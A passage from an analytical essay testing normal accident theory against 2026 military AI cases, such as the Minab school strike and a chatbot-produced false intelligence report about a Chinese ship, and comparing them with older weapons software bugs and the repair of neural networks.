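Automation can also loosen coupling. The American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, automatically tracks incoming fire and marks the areas around friendly aircraft where it must not shoot. This gives the operator a few seconds to confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre considers this combination of human and machine better than either alone, provided that training and culture keep the operator's check from becoming a formality.

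Taking people out of danger can also provide slack. A pilot who thinks a missile is coming may have to shoot first to survive, but an army can order an uncrewed aircraft to hold its fire and accept losing it if the threat turns out to be real. Scharre describes a similar rule for aircraft that lose contact with their controllers. They attack only targets that people have already approved and do not use lethal force to defend themselves. A commander may still be reluctant to apply this rule to an aircraft that is expensive or protects troops.

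Faster analysis gives people more time to check a decision only if commanders let them use the saved time that way. Suppose a staff has an hour to decide on a strike, and new software cuts the preparation from 40 minutes to five. The reviewers could now have 55 minutes instead of 20. But the staff could also spend the original 40 minutes preparing eight targets instead of one, which would leave the same reviewers 20 minutes to check all eight.

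## Military cases reported in 2026 tested against the theory

American planners used faster software to prepare more targets for the first strikes on Iran, and one of those targets was a school in Minab. That strike is the worst of a handful of cases reported in 2026 that bear on Perrow's theory. This section tests whether each case involved several interacting failures, as the theory requires, or the failure of a single part or person.

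### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting. It relies mainly on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, and reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths.

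The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

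In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main database for developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

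The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack. According to The New Indian Express, staff then had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Someone fed the school's entry, still marked as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven with the others, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials said Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts.

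The target still had to pass review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who remained highly confident throughout that the site was military. Some people at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. In recent years, specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets, although no rule required it. Defense Secretary Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab target.

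The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The site had become a school | Satellite images and the school's own website |
| American missiles hit it | UN investigators and unnamed US officials; Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Unnamed officials |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
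| Haste weakened the review | Unnamed officials |

The Pentagon's report could confirm or correct most of this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported within a week of the strike that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. By September, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete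 for several months.

### Stale data or tempo

Eighteen days after the strike, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people were at fault. His sources, mostly former military officials, said that Minab would have been a deliberate target, which staff select in advance and keep on a list compiled over decades. The military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, so on this account the mistake was made long before anyone used Maven. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made the error, since an internet search could have found the school.

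Bloomberg's sources accept that the data were stale but also blame the tempo and the reliance on Maven. Their account deserves more weight because they were closer to the investigation and spoke when it was nearly finished. They may still have had reasons to stress the cuts and the White House's haste, just as Palantir has reasons to stress the data. The two accounts also differ on how easy the error was to see. Albergotti wrote of "subtle changes" in the satellite images, but a football pitch and painted walls are fairly obvious changes.

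The two explanations are compatible. If staff prepare *n* targets, a share *s* of the entries is dangerously out of date, and review misses such an entry with probability *q*, the expected number of mistaken strikes is

*n* × *s* × *q*

Neglecting the database raises *s*. Faster software raises *n*, and haste may raise *q*. Suppose the software makes no errors, but 1 percent of database entries are out of date and review misses one in 20 of those. A campaign with 100 targets would then produce 0.05 mistaken strikes on average, and one with 1,000 would produce 0.5. If haste makes reviewers miss one in five, the larger campaign would produce an average of two.

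In the Minab case, the disputed part is how haste affected *q*. Staff had reviewed the building before, without wartime pressure, and had left the entry unchanged. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at something other than the entry. If six reviewers each independently miss one error in five, all six will miss the same error about once in 15,600 cases. But if they all take the classification from the same database, they can all miss the error every time, which makes their agreement another common-cause failure.

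Some of the missing checks would have used information from outside the database. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone began it for Minab. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who notice an anomaly commonly ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but they didn't know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The argument about tempo becomes much stronger if the Pentagon's report shows that staff dropped these steps for lack of time, and weaker if it shows that they took the steps and still approved the school as a target.

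### What kind of accident Minab was

On the published evidence, Minab was mostly a component failure that ordinary care would have prevented. One entry was wrong, and the error passed from step to step in the normal order of work. Anyone who knew the entry was wrong could have predicted the result. The weakness was also already known. Some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 government auditors flagged long-standing deficiencies in the database system. By the standard Perrow used to exclude Bhopal and Chernobyl, Minab was not a system accident either.

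UN investigators were harsher, writing that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This legal finding about a duty to check isn't binding, but it conflicts with any claim that the accident was unavoidable.

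Perrow's theory explains one part of the story better. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, but some of Maven's users thought the software identified such deficiencies. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that users' understanding of such tools quite often differs from the contractual terms. A user who believes the software checks the intelligence has less reason to check it himself, so this mistaken belief may have weakened human checking. This unplanned interaction between an organisation and its software probably helped the error survive, but it didn't create the error.

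The coupling was tight, but mostly because of a political choice. Buildings don't move, so commanders could have left a doubtful one off the first day's list. No published account describes a learned model misidentifying the school, so Maven's poor recognition rates in bad weather are not relevant to this case.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a near-miss during the war with Iran. In the spring, the US military received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

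An analyst asked a chatbot about information from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on a Chinese ship's manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the officers who received it treated it like any other. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had helped to produce it, and called off the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its voyage.

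Many outlets have repeated the story, but none adds confirmation because all rely on CNN and its unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and AFP got no immediate reply from Central Command for its report, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*. CNN could not determine what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The retellings also disagree on whether the analyst supplied the chatbot's material. Several describe the chatbot itself combining public information with secret signals intelligence, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it both. This matters because an analyst who supplied the material could have checked the answer against it, whereas if the chatbot found the material by itself, the analyst may never have seen the evidence behind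 the answer.

Some retellings exaggerated the story. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", which The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed to World War III. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* referred to "nuclear arms" in its headline, but the false report described only components. A boarding would have been a serious incident between two nuclear powers, but it would also have shown the boarding party what was in the hold. Like the bear at Duluth, the false report was therefore several steps short of a war.

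### How the near-miss began and ended

The ship case begins much like Sagan's false alarms. A small fault entered a system that made false information look real, as NORAD's message format did in June 1980. In 2026, when the analyst used AI a second time, it put a chatbot's guess into the form of a normal report. The formatting worked as intended, but it removed any sign that the claim came from a chatbot, which would have been the most useful warning for a reader.

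The 1980 error was easier to doubt because the random missile counts made no sense as an attack, whereas an intelligence officer might expect to read a paragraph about nuclear components on a Chinese ship during a war with Iran. But the officers planning the boarding had time to look again because a cargo ship is slow. In 1980, the bomber crews had started their engines within minutes.

The end of the case is harder to compare because nobody has explained why officials took that closer look. In 1980 officers used a cross-check that engineers had built in. If the military always examines the evidence before it boards a foreign ship, then an ordinary safeguard also worked in 2026, though late, which gives high reliability theory some support. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome was closer to that of the car on the runway at Volk Field. TechRadar notes that there is no information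 on what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

Sagan also found that organisations learned badly from such scares. One of CNN's sources said that AI tools had produced similar false claims elsewhere in the intelligence services. Officials said that different offices used different tools, with no single standard for verifying the output. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This resembles what Sagan described, but the claim that it had happened before comes from a single source, who gave no dates or numbers.

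In Perrow's terms, the ship case is a component failure followed by a missed check. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, the analyst didn't notice, and the error passed up the chain of command in the normal order. Opacity mattered at one point, because the answer was fluent and gave the analyst no sign that it was false. But the analyst could probably have stopped the sequence at the start by comparing the answer with the manifest, without understanding how the chatbot worked.

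### Zaporizhzhia and Somalia

On 6 July a Russian drone reportedly chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. This would be an important step in the use of autonomous weapons, but it was not necessarily an accident. If the drone's makers built it to pick targets and its crew launched it for that purpose, it failed only if it attacked something the crew did not want to hit. Wreckage may show that the drone could recognise targets, but it is unlikely to show what the crew intended, and Russia has little reason to publish that.

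In November, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, published an analysis of the early use of Maven in Somalia. Unlike a single case, a study of this kind can look for a pattern across many strikes, but showing that Maven caused the pattern is much harder. A rise in civilian deaths after the software arrived could also reflect changes in the number of strikes, the rules for approving them or the quality of local reporting. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which strikes staff had planned with Maven and compare them with similar strikes planned without it.

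### Three fighters over Kuwait

Friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters in a crowded and dangerous sky over Kuwait on 1 March, the day after Minab. No learned system is known to have played a part. The same day, a drone reached a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait undetected and killed six American soldiers. An Army report on that strike calls the opening Iranian attack on American bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II", according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

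On one day, defenders in one small country missed a real attacker, and friendly fire destroyed three aircraft. An air defence that fires more readily will let fewer drones through but hit more friendly aircraft. Patriot crews faced the same trade-off over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003, using software that engineers had written by hand. Too little is public to say whether the three losses were a normal accident or a simple mistake repeated.

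The shootdown is still a useful baseline because it was a serious friendly-fire accident in the Iran war that did not involve AI. Someone who looked only at the war's accidents with AI somewhere in the chain would find several and might conclude that AI had caused them. The American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after a misidentification, years before the military made Maven central to its operations.

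### What so few cases can show

These cases cannot establish an error rate. Even if Minab was the only mistaken target among the first 1,000, and the targets were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The real uncertainty is larger because the targets shared a database and so were not independent. Other mistakes may also have gone unreported if they killed nobody, or killed people in places without journalists.

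The ship report has no usable denominator for calculating an error rate either. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even if only one prompt in a million led to a dangerous false claim, there would be tens of such claims. CNN's sources revealed one case, months after it happened, and it may not have involved GenAI.mil.

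A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. If Bloomberg's account is right, the Minab case disproves the claim that several stages of human review are enough to stop a plain error. If CNN's sources are right, the ship case shows that a chatbot's mistake can go uncorrected until armed forces are on the move. But neither case shows that learned systems make accidents inevitable. Both errors were easy to recognize once someone looked, and the public evidence in neither case describes interacting failures that only an expert could have untangled.

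This is only weak evidence against applying normal accident theory to the systems that armed forces use today, because early explanations of accidents tend to be simple. "Stale data" could be such an explanation in 2026, as the faulty chip was in 1980. It is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why so many people trusted one entry.

An official report may not settle the matter. The Army's investigation of Port Shuaiba concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent deaths, but the Army has not released the report, which is heavily redacted and nearly 400 pages long. Soldiers who were there told CBS News that nobody had fortified the buildings against drones and that, before the war, they had seen intelligence placing the post on an Iranian target list.

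## Comparison with bugs in older weapons software

Little is public about what went wrong in the 2026 cases, but engineers have traced one older failure of weapons software to a single stored number. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The explanation is detailed enough to be a standard for comparing faults in learned systems with those in older, rule-based weapons software.

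### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment a crew switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimals, and the computer worked with only 24. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, infers that it kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. Multiplying 0.1 by 2²³ gives 838,860.8, but the computer stored 838,860. The missing 0.8 comes to 0.8/2²³, or about 0.000000095 seconds, at every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, so the error grew to

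3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why a timing error of a third of a second mattered. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. It then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate, and treated any object found there as a confirmed Scud. An error in the time moved the range gate away from the missile.

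Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, which would take about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO put the shift at 687 metres, five times the shift at which tracking failed.

The rounding error became dangerous because an earlier improvement to the software was incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the computer converts both times in the same way, the errors almost cancel. For pulses ten seconds apart, the remaining error would be about ten millionths of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two centimetres. Skeel found that the errors stopped cancelling because of a change engineers made when they adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate conversion routine, but not in all of the half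 a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second.

The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack and released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day too late. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. On 21 February the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery that long. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move every few hours to avoid detection, but in the Gulf it stayed in place to guard fixed sites. A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

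### The F-22s at the date line

On 11 February 2007, a group of F-22s, then the newest American fighters, left Hawaii for Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment and had to turn back. According to The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007), their navigation consoles all crashed as the longitude changed from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. These are the same line, but in a program that stores western longitudes as negative numbers, the value jumps from −180 to 180 there.

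Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force general, told CNN that the jets also lost their fuel systems and some of their communications, and that the pilots tried to reset the computers, failed, and followed their tankers home. He blamed an error in "a couple lines of the code" and said that engineers fixed it in 48 hours, according to the transcript in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*.

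The Air Force confirmed a software problem in the navigation system but, FlightGlobal reports, would not discuss the date line. The number of jets is uncertain. FlightGlobal gives 12, Scharre eight and The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) six. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) reports that ten F-22s reached Japan about a week later without incident.

### Four tests of a fault

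These cases suggest asking whether engineers can locate a fault, reproduce it, remove it without disturbing the rest of the system, and show that it is gone.

Engineers could trace, reproduce, correct and check the Patriot's clock error. GAO's staff examined the machine instructions that caused it. The error depended only on running time, so engineers could reproduce it by leaving a Patriot battery switched on. The new software compensated for the error, GAO checked the correction by calculation, and the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that long running might cause. Removing the error cleanly took more than one attempt, however, as the partly inserted conversion routine shows. Finding it also depended on records, which the Israelis collected with external data recorders. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because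 they feared an unexpected shutdown.

Now suppose that a learned classifier labels a fuel lorry as a missile launcher.

To locate a fault in ordinary software, programmers can record which statements each test runs. *FairFLRep* (2025), a study of neural network repair, explains that a statement is suspicious if many failing tests and few passing ones run it. In a neural network, researchers look for the parameters that contribute most to the wrong answers. *PRUNE* (2025) describes this as harder than locating faults in ordinary programs.

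In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried repairing a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. For each parameter in one layer, they measured how much it contributed to the output and how strongly it affected the error. They selected parameters that ranked high on both measures for pictures the network got wrong, and excluded those that also ranked high on both for pictures it got right. In the trials they describe in detail, this left between 16 and 309 parameters.

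Such a method finds parameters worth changing, which is different from finding a mistake. An engineer can see that the Patriot's stored number was wrong because it should have been 0.1, but no parameter in the classifier has a correct value to compare it with.

Faults are often easier to reproduce in a learned system. If someone has saved the picture of a misclassified lorry, the same classifier will almost certainly misclassify it again, and nobody has to run the system for 20 hours first, as with the Patriot. But the picture reproduces only that failure and does not show which other lorries the classifier will get wrong, whereas a formula gives the Patriot's error at any running time.

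The usual way to fix a classifier that misidentifies a lorry is to add pictures of similar lorries and retrain it. Retraining can cause negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The gain in accuracy is the share of cases corrected minus the share of negative flips. Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 pictures, and retraining corrects 400 of them but adds 300 new ones. The test report will show accuracy rising from 95 to 96 percent, but not the 300 new errors.

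*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips between two training runs of the same network on the same data. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured them after adding new classes, as an army would when a new type of enemy vehicle appeared. Both papers tried to prevent negative flips by training the new version to stay close to the old one where the old one was right. The table gives results on ImageNet photographs. For the experiment with added classes, it counts only photographs from the original classes.

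| Update | Error rate before | Error rate after | Pictures that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| The same, with Yan and colleagues' best single-model remedy | 30.2% | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| New classes added | 25.6% | 28.4% | 9.2% |
| The same, with Ricci and colleagues' remedy | 25.6% | 25.5% | 6.0% |

The remedies help a good deal but leave many new errors. On a smaller set of pictures, Ricci and colleagues reduced negative flips from 14 to 9.3 percent. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the worst simulated update improved a simple model for predicting hospital deaths overall, but the new model was wrong on 60 percent of the cases the old one had got right.

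Engineers can also change a few parameters instead of retraining the network. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) describes several tools that try to preserve correct behaviour. Nakagawa and colleagues used a search program that looked for better values for their selected parameters and penalised new errors on pictures the network had previously got right. They tried 66 settings, ten times each. For cars seen from the front or back, they found settings that caused no new errors on the class under repair, but accuracy hardly rose. For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up, but the network got some pictures wrong that it had previously got right. When they allowed no new errors in either the training or the test pictures, they could repair very few cases, sometimes one or none. The search also favoured errors that were easy to repair or had many similar cases, so errors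 on a rare vehicle would tend to be repaired last.

To check that the error is gone, a team can confirm that the classifier now labels the saved picture correctly and estimate its error rate on new pictures of lorries. But the repaired model needs a full set of new tests. Nakagawa and colleagues say that engineers can correct errors only on known data, and that preventing new errors on unknown data is inherently difficult. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) also describes updates after which a model still classifies a picture correctly but is easier to fool with a small alteration.

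### Does the way armies buy software explain the accidents?

The four tests concern the fault itself, but *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why armed forces end up with faulty software. Ding blames the "waterfall" model, in which officials set the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and users try it only near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the design. He argues that this leads to confusing displays, undiscovered weaknesses, and known problems left unrepaired.

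Ding derived predictions from his own theory, Perrow's theory and high reliability theory, then compared them with four American cases, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. He used investigation reports, declassified documents, an online forum on computer accidents, and interviews with engineers and officials.

The USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had asked for a display of how fast a target was climbing or descending. His managers refused, so operators had to work this out by comparing altitudes taken at different times. The managers had some good reasons, including limited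 space on the screen. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then held one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation report does not mention RCA.

A different explanation fits Perrow's theory better. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of a descending aircraft. Perrow described this sort of hidden interaction, but Ding replies that designers could have foreseen the danger and added an alert.

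The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let different stations take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens in place of mechanical throttles, and the programme had not consulted the Navy's own human factors specialists. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. High reliability theory would emphasise that the sailors on the bridge were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system.

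Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The software began to fail because there were so many flights, and the team corrected it within 12 hours while talking to its users. The military directed 2,627 flights in all.

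These cases show convincingly that investigations that examine only the crew miss important decisions. They do not show that Ding's theory explains military software accidents better in general. He chose the cases, all are American, and Kabul differs from the other three in more than how its software was made. Its planning tool was much less dangerous than a missile system, and users could report a slow screen at once. Ding accepts that the evidence often fits all three theories, and suggests that bad procurement can also explain why a system is so complex or its crew so badly prepared.

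He also uses Dhahran as an example, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the failure there. GAO's findings count against this. The Army could have worked out the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data, and American commanders could have used recorders as the Israelis did. An organisation that pursued early signs of trouble might well have told the battery to restart its computer.

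Ding expects new risks from AI, but points out that military AI will still be software. Much of the argument carries over to learned systems, which also need clear displays and requirements that match their use. Drone crews can tell developers that their drones will have to work in snow in the next war, just as Patriot crews could have told developers that batteries would stay switched on for days.

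His remedy of frequent updates suits opaque AI less well, because such updates work best when a change affects only what engineers meant to change. If each update of a target classifier turns even 2 percent of its answers from right to wrong, a team that corrects it within 12 hours may introduce new errors faster than users can find them. Users can report that the classifier misidentified a lorry, but unlike a sailor who dislikes a touch screen, they usually can't tell the developers what to change.

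### Different in kind, or only in degree?

The argument that faults in learned systems differ in kind from ordinary bugs runs as follows:

1. When ordinary software fails, some instruction is wrong or missing, and an engineer can in principle find it.
2. A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters that nobody chose one by one, so no single parameter is wrong in that sense.
3. Engineers can therefore repair the system only by changing its answers to examples, which also changes other answers.
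4. Without a cause to remove, they can show only that the failure has not recurred in tests.
5. An army therefore cannot make a learned system steadily safer by removing its faults one at a time.

The opposing argument holds that the difference is one of degree:

1. Ordinary software also fails in conditions that nobody planned for.
2. Repairs to ordinary software can also break something that worked.
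3. Testing cannot prove a large program free of faults either.
4. Engineers can already reproduce many faults in learned systems and repair some of them.
5. Learned systems therefore have more of the same problems, and the same remedies apply.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports much of the argument from degree, because the system's clock failed in unplanned use and an incomplete repair made it worse. Horowitz and colleagues observe that rule-based systems often perform poorly in new situations because they can only follow the rules they have. The *Vincennes* case weakens the claim that every ordinary failure comes from a bad instruction, since the Aegis display worked as specified but the specification omitted a requirement.

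Even if the difference is only one of degree, it is large. Reviewers who carefully searched the Patriot's program for every place that converted the time would have found the ones their colleagues had missed. Nobody can search a classifier in the same way for every answer that depends on what it has learned about lorries. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, 6.4 percent of the answers went from right to wrong even though nobody had tried to change anything.

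The claim that learned systems can't become steadily safer is too strong as well. Retraining can reduce the total number of errors, and the remedies for negative flips reduce the new errors that retraining introduces. Engineers have also proved some properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, while many ordinary programs have no such proofs.

The best argument for a difference in kind is a narrower one about what engineers learn from finding a fault. Once they understood the Patriot's clock, they could calculate when any battery would fail and tell every crew to restart it before then. Correcting a learned system's answer about one lorry gives them no such rule. Horowitz and colleagues made a similar practical distinction in 2019, noting that militaries had used rule-based automation for decades, even in nuclear operations. They thought learned systems were too immature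 to work without human control on such high-risk tasks.

### Old programs that nobody understands

Very large, old programs complicate both arguments. Suppose an air defence system has five million lines of code, and the people who wrote it have retired. No one understands the whole program, so in that sense it is as opaque as a neural network. In a report on large defence programs, GAO found unclear and changing requirements, tests against inaccurate models, and projects that never tested the whole system together. One of these projects, an upgrade of the warning computers at Cheyenne Mountain, was eight years late.

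An engineer may still be able to locate a fault in such a program. She can stop the program when a wrong value appears and trace that value back, instruction by instruction, without understanding the rest of the code. GAO's staff traced the Patriot's error through software that dated from about 20 years before the war. Removing the fault is riskier, because she may not know what else relies on the instruction she changes. Showing that the fault is gone may take an impractical amount of testing.

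Sometimes engineers cannot even reproduce the fault. NORAD's staff could never reproduce the exact failure behind the false alarm of November 1979, although all the software was conventional. A saved picture that fools a classifier is much easier to study. An old program can therefore do worse than a learned system on some of the four tests, and replacing a small classifier with millions of lines of rules would not necessarily make a weapon safer.

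### A learned component inside ordinary code

Most military systems that use a trained model surround it with ordinary software, which prepares the images and passes on the answers. If a system mislabels a lorry, the cause may therefore be an ordinary bug. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that trained vision models in use rarely fail because their parameters are bad, and more often fail because something changed when they were moved into a new system. The software may swap red and blue, rotate the image, or read the coordinates of a detected object in the wrong order. The model still runs and gives plausible answers, so nobody gets an error message.

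Researchers planted faults of this kind in four vision models and asked an AI agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, to diagnose and undo them by editing the parameters. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and correctly left all 21 healthy ones alone. On five kinds of fault that no prepared repair program covered, it succeeded in all 15 attempts, while a conventional program the researchers wrote afterwards succeeded in four. When the kind of fault was already known, such a program did almost as well as the agent.

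These repairs could be so exact because many of the faults were simple, reversible operations. If a conversion program has flipped part of a model back to front, flipping it again restores the original. If the model never learned to recognise lorries correctly, engineers have no correct version to restore. The agent also did worse when one fault hid another, and it sometimes missed faults that lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a suspect model with the original wherever possible. An army that keeps the delivered model and its outputs for a fixed set of images can therefore check, before paying for retraining, whether its own software has changed those outputs.

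## Comparison with engines and electrical systems

Engines and electrical systems are a more hopeful comparison for AI than old weapons software, because both were once very dangerous and most people now use them without worrying. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He sees nothing "intrinsically concerning" in its military use, though some particular uses, such as nuclear operations, do concern him.

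Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, take the analogy furthest. They describe a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, spreads into very many uses, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies and organisations change around it, which takes decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet carried radios in 1900, and the German air force had a complete set of radio equipment only in 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

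Ding and Dafoe's argument about military power also has implications for accidents. Electricity has no single accident rate, since it powers both reading lamps and missile firing circuits, and military AI will not have one either. Slow adoption would give engineers time to learn from small accidents. People will probably misjudge where the dangers are. Around 1900 many writers expected electric death rays, while Bradley Fiske, who led much of the US Navy's electrification, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

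Engines and wiring became safer largely because engineers learned to predict how they fail. This history doesn't show that AI will become as safe as electricity, because engineers may not be able to predict how learned systems fail.

### How engineers predict a failure

Steam at pressure *p* in a cylindrical boiler of radius *r* stretches the wall, which has thickness *t*. The stress in the wall is

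σ = *pr*/*t*

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a typical boiler on the steamboats of the Mississippi and its tributaries as 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron is 110 × 21/0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If the iron breaks at 45,000, the boiler has a safety margin of nearly five, somewhat less at the riveted seams. Corrosion that eats away half the wall halves the margin, so an inspector who measures the thickness can estimate the remaining margin.

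The formula also explains why a pressure test is informative. Stress rises steadily with pressure, so a boiler that holds 165 pounds today should also hold 110. This reasoning fails for learned classifiers because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong.

Many moving parts fail because cracks grow in them under repeated loads, and engineers can measure that growth in a laboratory. Suppose a crack in a fan blade becomes detectable at 1 millimetre, breaks the blade at 9 millimetres, and takes 6,000 flights to grow between those sizes. Inspecting the blade every 2,000 flights gives three chances to find the crack. If each inspection independently misses one crack in ten, all three will miss the same crack once in a thousand cases.

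The heat in a wire grows with the square of the current, so an engineer can choose a fuse that melts before the wire does. Faults in electronic parts are harder to spot. The chip that set off the false alarms of June 1980 had no crack for its users to find, but a manufacturer can still run thousands of identical chips and count how many fail.

### A century of exploding boilers

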